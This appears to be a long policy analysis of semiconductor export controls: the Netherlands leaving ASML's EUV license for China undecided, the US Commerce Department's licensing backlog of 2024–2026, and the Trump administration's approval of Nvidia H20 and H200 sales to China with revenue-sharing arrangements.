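Export licensing is based on the European Union's dual-use regulation, which leaves individual decisions to member states. The Dutch foreign ministry told the television program Nieuwsuur (2025) that the state secretary for foreign trade, or officials acting on their behalf, issued all export licenses. The type of application and the destination determine how senior the official must be. In 2019 the responsible politician was a full minister, Kaag.

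Other ministries have an interest in these cases. In April 2020, Kaag answered the parliamentary questions about the American 25% rule for both herself and the minister of economic affairs. But the government has not published what any of them advised on ASML's application, and nothing in Kaag's letter suggests a vote or a series of appeals between ministries like the one in Washington.

In principle, a Dutch exporter has more recourse against delay than an American one. Dutch administrative law generally allows an applicant to go to court when an authority fails to decide in time. The court can order the authority to decide, though the decision may be a refusal. There is no public sign that ASML tried this. A company that hopes for a license and will need many more from the same ministry has little reason to force a decision when it expects a refusal.

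Britain also leaves the decision to one department, the trade ministry, which takes advice from the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence. In the late 1980s the three disagreed about selling machine tools to Iraq, and their junior ministers settled the disputes among themselves. The public learned how only because the trial of three executives of an exporter, Matrix Churchill, collapsed in 1992 and led to a public inquiry under the judge Richard Scott. The ASML application has led to no such inquiry, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Dutch ministries disagreed.

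### What waiting achieved and what it cost

Leaving the application open let the Dutch government avoid choosing between the United States and China. The United States wanted the sale stopped, while the Chinese ambassador, Xu Hong, had reportedly made clear that a refusal might have consequences. While the application was pending, the machine stayed in the Netherlands, and Dutch officials could tell Beijing that they had refused nothing. They could also still grant the license later.

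ASML lost little from the delay. Wennink said it would have "zero impact" on the company's finances because ASML could send the machine to another buyer. The machine cost about $150 million, roughly 1% of ASML's 2019 sales. The company sold 26 EUV machines that year and expected to ship 35 in 2020. If ASML had depended on this one customer, it might have pushed harder for the license.

Because the Dutch government left the application pending, the public did not get an explanation. It was unclear at the time whether American officials feared military use of the chips or wanted to slow China's development of technologies such as 5G. To issue a reasoned refusal, the government would have had to choose a ground, and ASML could have contested it. Members of parliament who read the confidential annex could not discuss its contents in public. Other exporters had no precedent to go by, since a pending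 application does not show which customer, use or technology the government objects to.

Not deciding on the license still set a precedent in practice. In 2022 a member of parliament asked about an American request to add older machines to the "already existing export ban" on EUV. The Dutch government declined to discuss the request, citing confidentiality. No published rule banned EUV exports to China, but by then people described the absence of a license as a ban.

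### Published rules from 2023

ASML's next most advanced machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, needed no Dutch license, so the government could not stop their sale by waiting. ASML could keep shipping them until the government issued a rule.

The Netherlands, Japan and the United States agreed on restrictions at the end of January 2023. ASML (2023) pointed out on January 28 that the measures still had to become law, which would take time. In June the Dutch foreign trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced a license requirement that would take effect on September 1. She explained publicly that Dutch technology should not reach organizations that would "use the technology against us", as DutchNews.nl (2023) reports. ASML could therefore still ship the machines covered by the requirement without a Dutch license for seven months after the agreement.

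The rules now cover three groups of machines:

| ASML machines | Dutch license required | Position on China |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | Already in 2018 | No known sales |
| DUV, model NXT:2000i and newer | Since September 1, 2023 | ASML expected no licenses in 2024 |
| DUV, models NXT:1970i and 1980i | Since September 7, 2024 | ASML expected refusals for "a handful" of factories in 2024 |

The expectations come from Export Compliance Daily's *ASML Not Expecting Licenses for Several Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2024). The third group added little to the total restrictions. According to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), the company had applied to the US government for export licenses for those models and would now apply to the Dutch government instead.

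In February 2024, the government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that it had expected 24 applications at first and about 20 a year after that. It had granted a few licenses for China. It had also partly revoked one, which affected a small number of Chinese customers, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* of January 1, 2024. The government only had to let a license expire to stop EUV shipments, but it had to revoke one to stop these DUV shipments. A member of parliament asked why it had granted the license only to retract it so quickly. The minister, Geoffrey van Leeuwen, replied that such machines help to make chips for advanced weapons, and that officials look at "the risk of undesirable end use", according to Toby Sterling of Reuters. This reason is general, but Kaag had not publicly given even a general reason about the EUV application.

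Companies can also tell from published rules when they must apply for a license. In later answers to the Tweede Kamer, the government said it defines controls by technical characteristics for this reason, and that the controls apply to products rather than particular companies. Decisions on individual applications remain confidential.

### American pressure in late 2026

Members of Congress want the Dutch to go further. The MATCH Act, introduced in both houses on April 2, 2026, would give allied countries 150 days to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) explains that if they don't, BIS could extend American controls to foreign machines containing US technology. The bill would also end servicing of machines ASML has already installed in China.

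In June the current minister answered parliament's questions about the bill. Sjoerdsma (2026), in *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma (Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking)*, objects mainly to one country's laws applying in another. The bill also calls for a presumption of denial for whole countries, while Dutch policy is to judge each application on its merits, whatever the destination. Sjoerdsma wrote that export control is not an export ban. That fairly describes the written rules, but for EUV machines bound for China, the outcome since 2019 has been the same as a ban. By November 18 the government had formally rejected the bill, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

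The bill would change the effect of Dutch inaction. In 2019, inaction gave the US government what it wanted by keeping the machine in the Netherlands. For DUV machines and their maintenance, inaction now mostly lets trade continue under existing Dutch rules. Under the bill, inaction past the 150-day limit would trigger American controls.

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that some American officials had told ASML they were concerned that China might have one of its EUV machines despite the restriction. ASML had denied earlier rumors that it had broken the rules. In *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (Sjoerdsma 2026), the minister wrote in July that Dutch authorities had no reason at that point to take enforcement action. He would not say whether Washington had shared any evidence, and the suspicion remains unproven.

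### Why delay did not weaken this control

Delay produced a restriction in this case that has lasted more than seven years, although people who want strict controls often complain about delay. The main reason is that an EUV machine needed a license and ASML no longer had one, so the export stayed blocked while officials made no decision. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on dual-use exports, already covered EUV technology, and China is not a member, so Dutch officials did not have to write or defend a new rule.

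The DUV machines are a useful comparison because the same company sold them to the same country under pressure from the same ally. The months of negotiation and drafting in 2023 favored the buyers, because ASML could ship DUV machines in the meantime. The comparison is imperfect, since ASML has competitors in DUV and the risks differ, but those differences do not explain why it could ship DUV machines during the talks and not EUV machines.

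ASML was the only supplier of the machine, so the Dutch government alone could keep it from every Chinese buyer. If SMIC could have bought an equivalent machine elsewhere, the default would have achieved less, because a delay would have lost ASML the order to a competitor and given it a much better argument for a quick decision. ASML's full order book also removed the commercial pressure that usually pushes a ministry to decide.

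The restriction also depended on political will. Any later minister can approve a pending application without repealing a law or explaining a change of policy. The restriction lasted because successive Dutch governments remained unwilling to approve a sale and Washington kept asking them not to.

China still made advanced chips without the machine. Chinese manufacturers turned to DUV machines and bought more than $13 billion worth of them between 2024 and early 2026, after the Dutch rules had taken effect. More than 300 DUV machines are now thought to be running in China. Engineers can use them to make advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI processors, by exposing each wafer several times, although this costs more and produces more defects. In a 2024 question to the government, the Tweede Kamer pointed to another gap: Chinese companies combined ASML's older machines with advanced American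 etching tools, which the United States did not restrict until October 2022, more than three years after the EUV license expired.

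## The American license backlog of 2024 to 2026: short of staff or held on purpose

American exporters have complained since early 2025 that BIS is leaving thousands of license applications open, as the Dutch government did with one application for years. BIS, however, reports that it took an average of 62 days per application in 2025, well within its 90-day limit. It has lost many experienced staff, which could cause long waits even if no one intended them. But its leaders also stopped work on new applications for a time that year, and have since insisted on reviewing licenses themselves. The pause was deliberate, and applications for China have probably been waiting for policy decisions too. The loss of staff explains part of the other delays.

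### Slower licensing before 2025

Licensing slowed before President Trump returned to office in January 2025. The average application took 60 days in calendar 2024, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), up from 38 days in fiscal 2023, which ended just before BIS tightened its chip rules in October 2023.

Those rules led to the disputes that overwhelmed the Operating Committee. BIS official Eileen Albanese said in January 2024 that the committee was "never designed to handle a large quantity of cases in dispute", Export Compliance Daily reports. While the other agencies were learning the complicated rules, they disagreed with BIS about applications for advanced chips and chipmaking tools. Albanese said BIS had dealt with most of these problems and exporters would now see shorter waits.

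Disputes probably did not cause the whole increase, and ordinary applications must have slowed down too. At about 38,000 applications a year, an average increase of 22 days adds up to about 836,000 extra days of waiting. Even if disputes had more than tripled, from 614 a year to 2,000, each would have had to take over 400 days longer to account for all of it.

Albanese also said that BIS had approved few recent applications for Huawei, even for low-level items, because the Biden administration was reviewing its policy toward the company. This was close to a hold, since a staff shortage would not affect only one buyer.

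### The pauses of 2025

Around February 5, 2025, BIS stopped processing many new applications. It made no announcement, but its licensing officers confirmed to a law firm that they were to "hold without action" everything filed after that date, according to Buchanan's *Department of Commerce Pauses Processing of All New Export License Applications* (2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association told members that its sources knew of no "formal hold", in an internal message quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025). The message attributed the delays to the acting under secretary, James Rockas, who had asked to review licenses "to ensure policy alignment". Officers had put some applications on hold in the meantime. The accounts differ on whether there was a formal order, but in both, applications stopped because BIS's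 leadership wanted to examine them.

A former senior official wrote to every member of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees BIS, that BIS staff were printing out applications on which all the agencies had already agreed, so that Rockas could decide them personally. Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025) quotes the letter. The official called the practice a direct violation of the 2018 export control law, which is debatable because only the overall 90-day limit applies once the agencies agree. The letter is unusually precise evidence of where applications were stuck, but its author is anonymous, and BIS did not respond to questions about the pause.

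BIS replaced Rockas in late February and resumed some license processing. Its online tracking system showed that some applications once marked "Hold Without Action" had gone to the other agencies, and BIS approved at least one license on February 25. Several industry lawyers believed BIS was still holding applications to export advanced technology to China. Over the following weeks, BIS lifted and reimposed the pause several times.

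Jeffrey Kessler, a trade lawyer, took over as under secretary in March. Export Compliance Daily's *US to Shun Export Control Dialogues, Seek Massive Increase in China Penalties* (2025) reports that he said communication with people outside BIS should be "very cabined-in", though staff could still discuss the details of a pending application with the company that had filed it. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Halting Many China-Related Exports, With More to Come, Sources Say* (2025) reports that in late May BIS also began suspending and revoking licenses it had already granted for exports to China, which holding new applications could not have stopped. Some of these licenses were for chip-design software and civil aviation goods.

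In June a BIS official, Tim Mooney, told a panel of industry advisers that licenses were moving but that some were taking "a little bit longer". One adviser replied that they had not seen a license since January. Katherine Moy, a trade lawyer at Microsoft, said licensing had "basically ground to a halt" over six months, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Still 'Discussing' Replacement for AI Diffusion, Seeing Lengthy Licensing Times* (2025). By August thousands of applications were stalled. One American official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades, according to Marine Link's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025). BIS was still approving some licenses, especially for allied countries.

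A government shutdown slowed reviews for 43 days in the last quarter of 2025, adding at most that long to any one application. Officials had already described the backlog in August.

### Staff and workload

BIS had few people to spare even before the departures. Its Export Administration unit, which reviews applications and writes rules, had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, according to GAO. The unit processed 24,782 applications in 2013 and 37,943 in 2023, an increase from about 114 to 174 per position. BIS last made a long-term staffing plan in 2016, and GAO found no sign that BIS had used it after fiscal 2017.

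Departures since fiscal 2023 explain the backlog better than flat staffing alone, because BIS had about the same number of positions that year, when the average application took 38 days. Transport Topics reports that nearly a fifth of Export Administration's staff had left by April 2026, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licensing. Ten of the unit's 12 most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025. Two former officials told Export Compliance Daily early that year that BIS was already "one employee deep" in many technologies. A single resignation could leave nobody qualified to review applications for one of those technologies.

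BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025. If a fifth of Export Administration's 218 positions had been empty all year, each remaining employee would have processed about 175 on average, almost the same as in 2023. That would be consistent with a simple staff shortage, in which fewer people each do as much as before. But some of the departures came after the year began, so output per person probably fell somewhat.

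Public figures also support a rough estimate of how much the backlog grew in 2025. Two people familiar with the data told Bloomberg that BIS processed about 25% fewer applications that year than in 2024, which would put the 2024 total near 40,700. A person familiar with BIS's operations, who defended the bureau, said that the number of applications fell by 15%. If BIS had kept up with new applications in 2024, companies would have filed about 34,600 in 2025, some 4,000 more than it processed. The estimate depends on anonymous sources, but it fits reports of thousands of waiting applications.

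BIS is getting more money, mostly for work other than licensing. In his July testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked Congress to increase the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669. He also asked for 38 more positions in Export Administration, for engineers and technical experts who would support enforcement. His request did not indicate that he regarded a shortage of licensing officers as the cause of the delays.

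### The under secretary's review

BIS handles more than a hundred licenses a day, and earlier under secretaries rarely took part in individual decisions. According to Transport Topics, Kessler has insisted since 2025 on being able to review and veto nearly every license, and has a computer system for doing so. William Reinsch, who once ran BIS, writes in CSIS's *Management Matters* that the under secretary must review every application.

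The difference between those accounts matters because reviewing all 30,500 applications at five minutes each would take Kessler more than 2,500 hours a year, longer than a normal working year. If he looks at only a selection and lets the rest through, his review might add little delay. The person who defended BIS to Bloomberg said the administration had taken more control over the bureau's work but denied that this had caused a backlog.

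When companies complain about delays, Kessler reportedly tells them to call him if they want a license approved. Reinsch writes that the only reliable way to get action is for a senior company official to meet the under secretary in person. If a call is enough to get a license issued, the licensing officers must already have done most of the work on it. The arrangement favors large companies, whose executives can get a meeting.

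The queue for Under Secretary Kessler's approval comes from both a shortage and a choice, because his time is limited and BIS decided to make licenses depend on it. Hiring more licensing officers would not shorten this queue, and might lengthen it by sending him reviewed applications faster.

### How long exporters wait

BIS publishes an average for all the applications it completes. The Semiconductor Industry Association has collected figures from its members, and the think tank CSIS has surveyed technology exporters. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China, surveyed companies in July 2026, and Zheng reports the results in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*.

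| Source | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security | All completed applications | Average of 38 days in fiscal 2023, 60 in 2024, 62 in 2025 |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | Members' chip exports to allies, first half of 2025 | Average of 76 days |
| CSIS | 31 firms' own averages, January to March 2026 | More than 180 days at 56% of firms |
| Zheng | 31 companies' pending licenses, July 2026 | At least three months at 66% of companies, one to two years at 31% |

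The 76-day figure may overstate the wait for ordinary sales to allies. BIS's defender told Bloomberg that chips need a license for allied countries only if they could be used in missiles or if the buyer is on a US blacklist, so the sales that do need one are likely to require closer review. The period it covers also includes the pauses of early 2025.

CSIS warns that firms with bad experiences were more likely to respond to its survey. It distributed the survey through three industry associations that want faster licensing, and nearly all the respondents were large companies. The percentages are consistent with 27 answers to the question about review times, so 56% would mean 15 firms. Nine of them reported averages between 300 and 390 days. The survey also counts each firm equally, so a firm with three slow applications for China has as much weight as one with hundreds of quick ones for Canada.

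The Business Council's figures are for companies, not applications, so a company with one application open for 18 months is in the 31% even if BIS approved its other 50 within weeks. But 56% of the companies said comparable licenses took one to three months before this administration, so the long waits are new for many of them.

### Why the average can stay low

BIS can calculate an application's processing time only after it closes the application. Suppose companies file 100 applications. BIS closes 80 of them after 40 days each, and the other 20 have been waiting for 300 days. The published average is 40 days because it covers only the 80 closed applications. The average for all 100 is (80 × 40 + 20 × 300) / 100 = 92 days, and it will keep rising until BIS decides the other 20.

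If BIS closed those 20 applications the next day, its published average would rise from 40 to about 92, even though every waiting exporter would then have an answer. An agency can therefore keep its average down, intentionally or not, by leaving its oldest applications open.

The BIS average and the surveys can both be right, even without counting the applications still open, because wait times may differ by type of application. If 5% of the applications BIS completed in 2025 took 240 days, the other 95% needed to average only about 53 days for the overall average to be 62. The slow 5% could include all the applications from semiconductor companies that sell to China.

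The example with 20 waiting applications is invented, and nobody outside the government knows the real share. BIS's annual report omits the number of pending applications and their ages, which Congress would need to judge how serious the backlog is.

### Signs of a deliberate hold

An exporter waiting for an answer cannot easily tell a staff shortage from a deliberate hold, but the two should delay applications at different stages. If BIS has too few officers, most applications should wait near the start, before anyone takes them up, or while an overworked engineer studies the technology. If BIS's leaders are holding applications, officers and reviewing agencies can finish their work, and the applications then stop just before BIS issues the license.

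The February 2025 hold is the clearest case by this test. The former official's letter described applications on which every agency had agreed, so the only review left was the one the acting under secretary had added.

There is similar evidence for China a year later. Several firms told CSIS that BIS appeared to be holding applications for certain countries, mainly China, at the final approval stage until its leaders issued policy guidance. The firms may have been guessing from the application statuses they could see or from what officers told them. But a shortage of licensing officers would not explain why applications wait at that stage.

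A hold can also single out a destination, whereas a staff shortage should slow all the applications that the same officers handle. In the CSIS survey, the median review time was 210 days for firms that named China as a primary market and 135 days for the others. This is weaker evidence of a hold than the gap suggests, because the second group had only seven firms and the survey had no question comparing a firm's applications for China with its others. In 2022, before there was any talk of a hold, applications for China already took about twice as long as others, a proportionally larger gap than the one in the survey.

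Other evidence points to a staff shortage. Firms in the same survey complained that BIS took a long time to assign an officer and had too few staff who understood semiconductors. A trade consultant told Reuters in 2025 about delays for sensors, radars and sonar going to Latin America, where a policy hold on China would not apply. The 135-day median for firms that do not depend on China also exceeds the legal limit. A shortage of officers could explain these delays, although a queue for the under secretary's approval could also have caused some of them.

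The most useful sign of who is delaying a license is whether the reviewing agencies have finished, which the government could check. State, Defense and Energy send their recommendations through Defense's computer system, so officials could compare the date of the last recommendation on each application with the date BIS issued the license. A long gap after unanimous approval would suggest that BIS's leadership caused the delay, while late recommendations would suggest that the other agencies did. Exporters seem to suspect BIS more. In the Business Council's survey, 30% of respondents said that BIS largely or moderately followed its procedures and timelines, compared with 47% for the other export control agencies. These are opinions, though, from companies that deal mainly with BIS.

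On this evidence, the pause of early 2025 was a deliberate hold, and some of the delays for China since then were probably deliberate too. The evidence for other countries is mixed, so a single decision should not be blamed for the whole backlog.

### BIS's defense

The administration denies that it has stopped licensing. In its report for fiscal 2025, BIS says that it processed applications "expeditiously" and in about the same time as the year before, despite the shutdown. Kessler reportedly told staff at a February 2026 meeting that there was no pause and that the agency's statistics showed no change in how it issued licenses. Some of those present reportedly groaned. The person who defended BIS to Bloomberg called accounts of the meeting false.

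Kessler argues more broadly that the old system was fast because it was lax. In July 2026, he told the House committee that under Biden, BIS had been "rubber-stamping" licenses even for sensitive technologies and companies on the Entity List. Nazak Nikakhtar, who performed the duties of under secretary in Trump's first term, supported his approach and said that "massive geopolitical issues" now framed the relationship with China.

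The argument has some force. Stephen Coonen, the Defense official who resigned over exports to China, complained that his department's leaders failed to press their objections. If he was right, every agency could agree to a harmful sale, and a skeptical under secretary might catch it.

But stricter review should produce more refusals rather than more unanswered applications. BIS has refused some sales. The trade consultant who spoke to Reuters had filed about two dozen applications to send chipmaking equipment to China, and received four denials on one day in July 2025. When an application has waited for a year, nobody outside BIS can tell whether the bureau's leaders are studying the sale or avoiding a decision that might upset negotiations with Beijing.

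### What Congress asked

Members of both parties are concerned about the delays. These delays were one reason for a bipartisan bill on BIS's licensing that passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in June 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *Licence Enhancement Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee* (2026).

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Kessler and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on July 29, 2026, to ask whether BIS was refusing to process certain applications, whether Kessler was reviewing them personally, and whether reduced staffing was the reason for longer waits (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She also asked how many applications BIS had received and how many it had processed. Those totals would show how much the backlog had grown without revealing anything about a particular company.

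Another question in the letter was whether the Operating Committee and the Advisory Committee on Export Policy were meeting regularly. If they were not, disputed applications would stall after the agencies had given their recommendations, because no agency could appeal until the Operating Committee's chair made a decision. It would be hard to blame this on a shortage of licensing officers, since the committees consist of a few officials from each department. The letter also raised the lack of new Entity List entries, a separate kind of delay that lets trade continue.

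Warren set a deadline of August 12. It is unclear whether Commerce replied. She also asked for BIS's annual report for 2024, the year the average rose to 60 days.

### The position in late 2026

Waits remained long for at least some chips. In November, Nvidia said the review and licensing of its H200 sales to China had taken more than half a year, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

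ASML's most advanced machine had no substitute, but for many other goods, the delay has not kept the technology from Chinese buyers. In the Business Council's survey, 82% of companies said that non-American suppliers offered comparable alternatives to the items in their pending licenses, and 73% reported losing sales to Chinese competitors because of delays. The companies have an interest in saying so, and a comparable product may still be worse.

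BIS will soon have more applications to decide under the November rule on advanced chips and data centers. For many of them, officers will have to find out who rents a data center's computers, which takes more work than checking a delivery address. Kessler's budget request, made four months before the rule, included no additional staff for this work.

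## Nvidia's H20 and H200: presidential approval and the licenses that followed

In July 2025 the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China, and in December President Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200. Nvidia still needed export licenses for both, so the agencies could argue about who would get the chips, how many, and on what terms. The H200 review lasted months, partly because the State Department wanted tighter conditions, and Chinese officials then discouraged or blocked many of the purchases that BIS had approved.

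### How the chips compare

Nvidia designed the H20 to be weaker than its best chips so that it would comply with American export controls. It is suited to inference, which means running an AI model that is already trained. Chris Miller, a historian of the semiconductor industry, said in KIOS's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025) that the H20 was still better than many, perhaps most, Chinese chips.

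The H200 came out in 2023, and Nvidia did not weaken it for China. It significantly outperforms the H20 and can train large modern AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. When Trump approved it, Nvidia's main product line was Blackwell, one generation newer. In January 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* put the H200 about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips. By November it was two generations behind the newest line, Vera Rubin.

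Supporters of the sales stress this gap. Critics compare the H200 with Chinese companies' own chips, all of which were less powerful in December 2025. Both comparisons change while an application is pending, since Nvidia and its Chinese competitors keep releasing new chips.

### The H20 in 2025

Until April 2025 Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a license, so delay in restricting it helped the buyers. In February, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for controls after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that rivaled American ones. Officials had been preparing a restriction for months, but a staff shortage at BIS slowed them down. KIOS reports that Chinese technology companies expected the restriction and stocked up, buying $16 billion of H20 chips in the first quarter of the year.

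On April 4 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. The White House then put the restriction on hold. One source linked the change to Nvidia's promise to invest in AI data centers in the United States.

The reprieve ended that same month, when BIS sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company immediately, without a published rule. The preparations had taken months, but once the letter arrived, Nvidia needed BIS to act before it could ship.

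The administration changed course in July, shortly after Huang met Trump. Mint's *With billions at risk, Nvidia CEO buys his way out* describes Huang's argument that restrictions would push Chinese companies toward self-reliance, and his offer to invest as much as $500 billion in the United States. Beijing responded by clearing a $35 billion deal between American makers of chip-design software, after holding up the deal for about a year.

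Weeks later Nvidia was still waiting for its licenses. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export* attributed the delay to the general backlog at BIS. In early August, at a White House meeting, Trump asked Huang for 20% of Nvidia's chip sales to China in exchange for the licenses, and Huang bargained him down to 15%. White House technology staff had not vetted the proposal before Trump made it. If the licenses had been held up pending that agreement, however, more licensing officers would not have produced them sooner.

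The licenses were of limited use. Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia in July about possible "back doors" in the H20, and Nvidia denied there were any. By December, Chinese officials had spent three months discouraging the country's leading technology companies from using the chip, and had banned some from using it.

### Whether the government may charge for a license

The 2018 export control law forbids the government from charging a fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering a license application. Trump came close to describing such a fee when he explained his deal with Nvidia. He told reporters he wanted the company to pay "because I'm giving you a release", according to NPR's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (2025).

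The administration could reply that a share of later sales is not a charge for considering an application, and that Nvidia agreed to pay it. That reply would be stronger if Nvidia could have refused to pay and still received its licenses. The Constitution also prohibits taxes on exports from any state, but it is less clear that this prohibition covers chips made in Taiwan and shipped from there to China.

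The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* suggests that Congress examine whether the government has authority to take proceeds from licensed chip sales. It also reports that some former officials were concerned that the U.S. government had traded national security decisions for revenue or trade concessions, after years of refusing to bargain with China over export controls. Taking proceeds also complicates the license review, because the agencies must judge the danger of a sale from which their own government will profit.

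### The approval of December 8, 2025

Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could ship the H200 to approved customers in China, and that the United States would receive 25%. A year later, Huang told members of Congress that Trump had first asked for 50%, that he himself had offered 15%, and that they had settled on 25%, according to Focus' *Трамп вимагав половину доходу Nvidia від продажу H200 Китаю*, a Ukrainian report on the transcript. Huang called the payment a license fee rather than a share of revenue, although the 2018 law prohibits charging fees for export license applications.

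The approval came just over a month after Nvidia gave $25 million toward Trump's new White House ballroom. Huang denied any connection, and Minval Politika's *Трамп хотел от Nvidia половину выручки, но Хуанг сбил цену* notes that the transcript contains no evidence that the gift was a condition of the approval.

Several members of the administration, led by Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, argued that selling American chips to China would reduce demand for Chinese ones and so discourage companies like Huawei from catching up. Chris McGuire, who had worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, called the chips "the one thing holding China back in AI" in Asia Financial's *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China*. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank critical of the sales, later argued that China was using them to gain time for a fuller move to domestic chips.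 If that is right, the sales might ease China's transition to self-reliance rather than prevent it.

### The January 2026 rule, clause by clause

Five weeks after the announcement, BIS published a rule that replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two performance ceilings. An exporter must meet nine requirements to qualify.

| Requirement | What the applicant provides | Main source of the information |
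|---|---|---|
| Sales record | Number of chips shipped to American customers, technical specifications, and any changes to them | Exporter |
| US supply | Data showing that exports will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity | Exporter |
| Volume cap | Evidence that China and Macau will get no more than 50% of the computing power shipped to American customers | Exporter |
| Barred users | Confirmation that no military, weapons-related or blacklisted party will receive the chips or use them remotely | Exporter |
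| Customer checks | Description of how the buyer screens its own customers | Buyer |
| Remote users | List of intended cloud customers from China and seven other places | Buyer |
| Cloud services | Assurance that the buyer will not pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users | Buyer |
| Physical security | Description of how the buyer protects the chips | Buyer |
| Independent test | Certificate from an American laboratory | Laboratory |

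The volume cap is based on US sales of the same chip model, counted from its first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application. A chip that has sold well in the United States for two years therefore starts with a large allowance, which grows with further US sales. For BIS to approve 100,000 chips of one model for China, the exporter must have shipped at least 200,000 of that model to US customers.

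The supply requirement is potentially much stricter. It covers delays to American orders for any of the exporter's advanced chips, including chips newer than the H200. The exporter must also show that it will not divert factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. In December Nvidia was considering making more H200s because Chinese orders exceeded its capacity. Depending on how skeptical it was, an agency could accept Nvidia's assurance that new production for China does not take up capacity that American customers could use, or argue that almost any such production does.

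The clause on barred users covers military users, as the export regulations define them, and parties on the Entity List and certain sanctions lists. It does not mention the Defense Department's list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. A company on that list can therefore qualify as a buyer unless the clause bars it on other grounds.

Much of the rest depends on what the Chinese buyer tells Nvidia. The buyer describes its screening, names its cloud customers, and promises not to give a barred party remote access to a model trained on the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will routinely confirm that relevant certifications are accurate, but the nine requirements don't include an inspection after delivery.

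The laboratory test is more independent. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in any party to the sale. It checks a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. This would catch a more powerful chip with a false label, but it would not show who will use the chips.

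### Why the chips have to pass through the United States

The January rule does not mention the 25% payment, though some press accounts describe it as a condition of the rule. Trump imposed it in a separate proclamation, as a tariff on importing certain advanced chips into the United States. Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues (2026) explain in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* how the two documents work together. Only exports from the United States qualify for case-by-case review, and the chips must be tested there first. Nvidia therefore has to bring foreign-made chips into the country, and presumably pay the tariff, before sending them to China. The tariff exempts imports that help build up the American technology supply chain, so it need not raise the price of chips for American data centers.

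Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, confirmed the purpose of this arrangement in closed testimony in December 2026. According to Meeks's account in The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*, Teter had warned Nvidia that there was no legal or constitutional way simply to hand company profits to the government, and the administration then devised the tariff as a workaround. This is a summary by an opponent of the sales, but it fits the design of the rule. A laboratory in Taiwan could have tested the same chips, so the requirement to test them on American soil makes more sense as a way to collect the money.

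The Chinese government reportedly feared that the chips might contain hidden vulnerabilities. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* links this fear to the chips' detour through American territory.

### State's hold in early 2026

Commerce had sent H200 applications to State, Energy and Defense by December 18, according to Newsmax's *US Review May Mean Advanced Nvidia AI Chip Sales to China* (2025). The written policy was still a presumption of denial, so an agency that opposed a sale could simply cite that policy. Once the new rule took effect on January 15, an agency had to give a reason specific to the application.

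The conditions BIS would attach to the licenses were also unsettled. In January, Teter joined a call with more than a dozen officials working on them and said of Trump, "He wants this to go fast." Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which summarizes a report by the news site Semafor, describes two of the proposed conditions. Before a shipment, sellers would have to identify the companies that would rent the chips from the buyer through the cloud. They would also have to screen every customer whose order exceeded a few thousand chips. Teter called the first a deal-killer. Nvidia wanted the second to apply only to purchases of tens of thousands of chips.

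Chinese buyers also commented on the license conditions. According to a House Foreign Affairs Committee summary of Teter's testimony, Kessler gave Teter the draft conditions and asked him to present the Chinese companies' views to the agencies. Alibaba and ByteDance had sent Nvidia their edits. Commerce told reporters that agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with applicants (Khaleej Times, *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US*, 2026). Consulting the buyers has some practical value, because a condition they cannot carry out is ineffective. But these conditions were meant to constrain the same companies, and it is unclear whether Commerce accepted any of their changes.

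In early February the Financial Times reported that Commerce had completed its analysis and that State was pressing for tougher restrictions to make it harder for China to use the chips in ways that would undermine American security. According to Asia Financial, Chinese customers were not placing orders until they knew whether Nvidia would get the licenses and what conditions would apply. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that a Commerce official told Congress on February 24 that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China.

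### Was State reviewing the sales or obstructing them?

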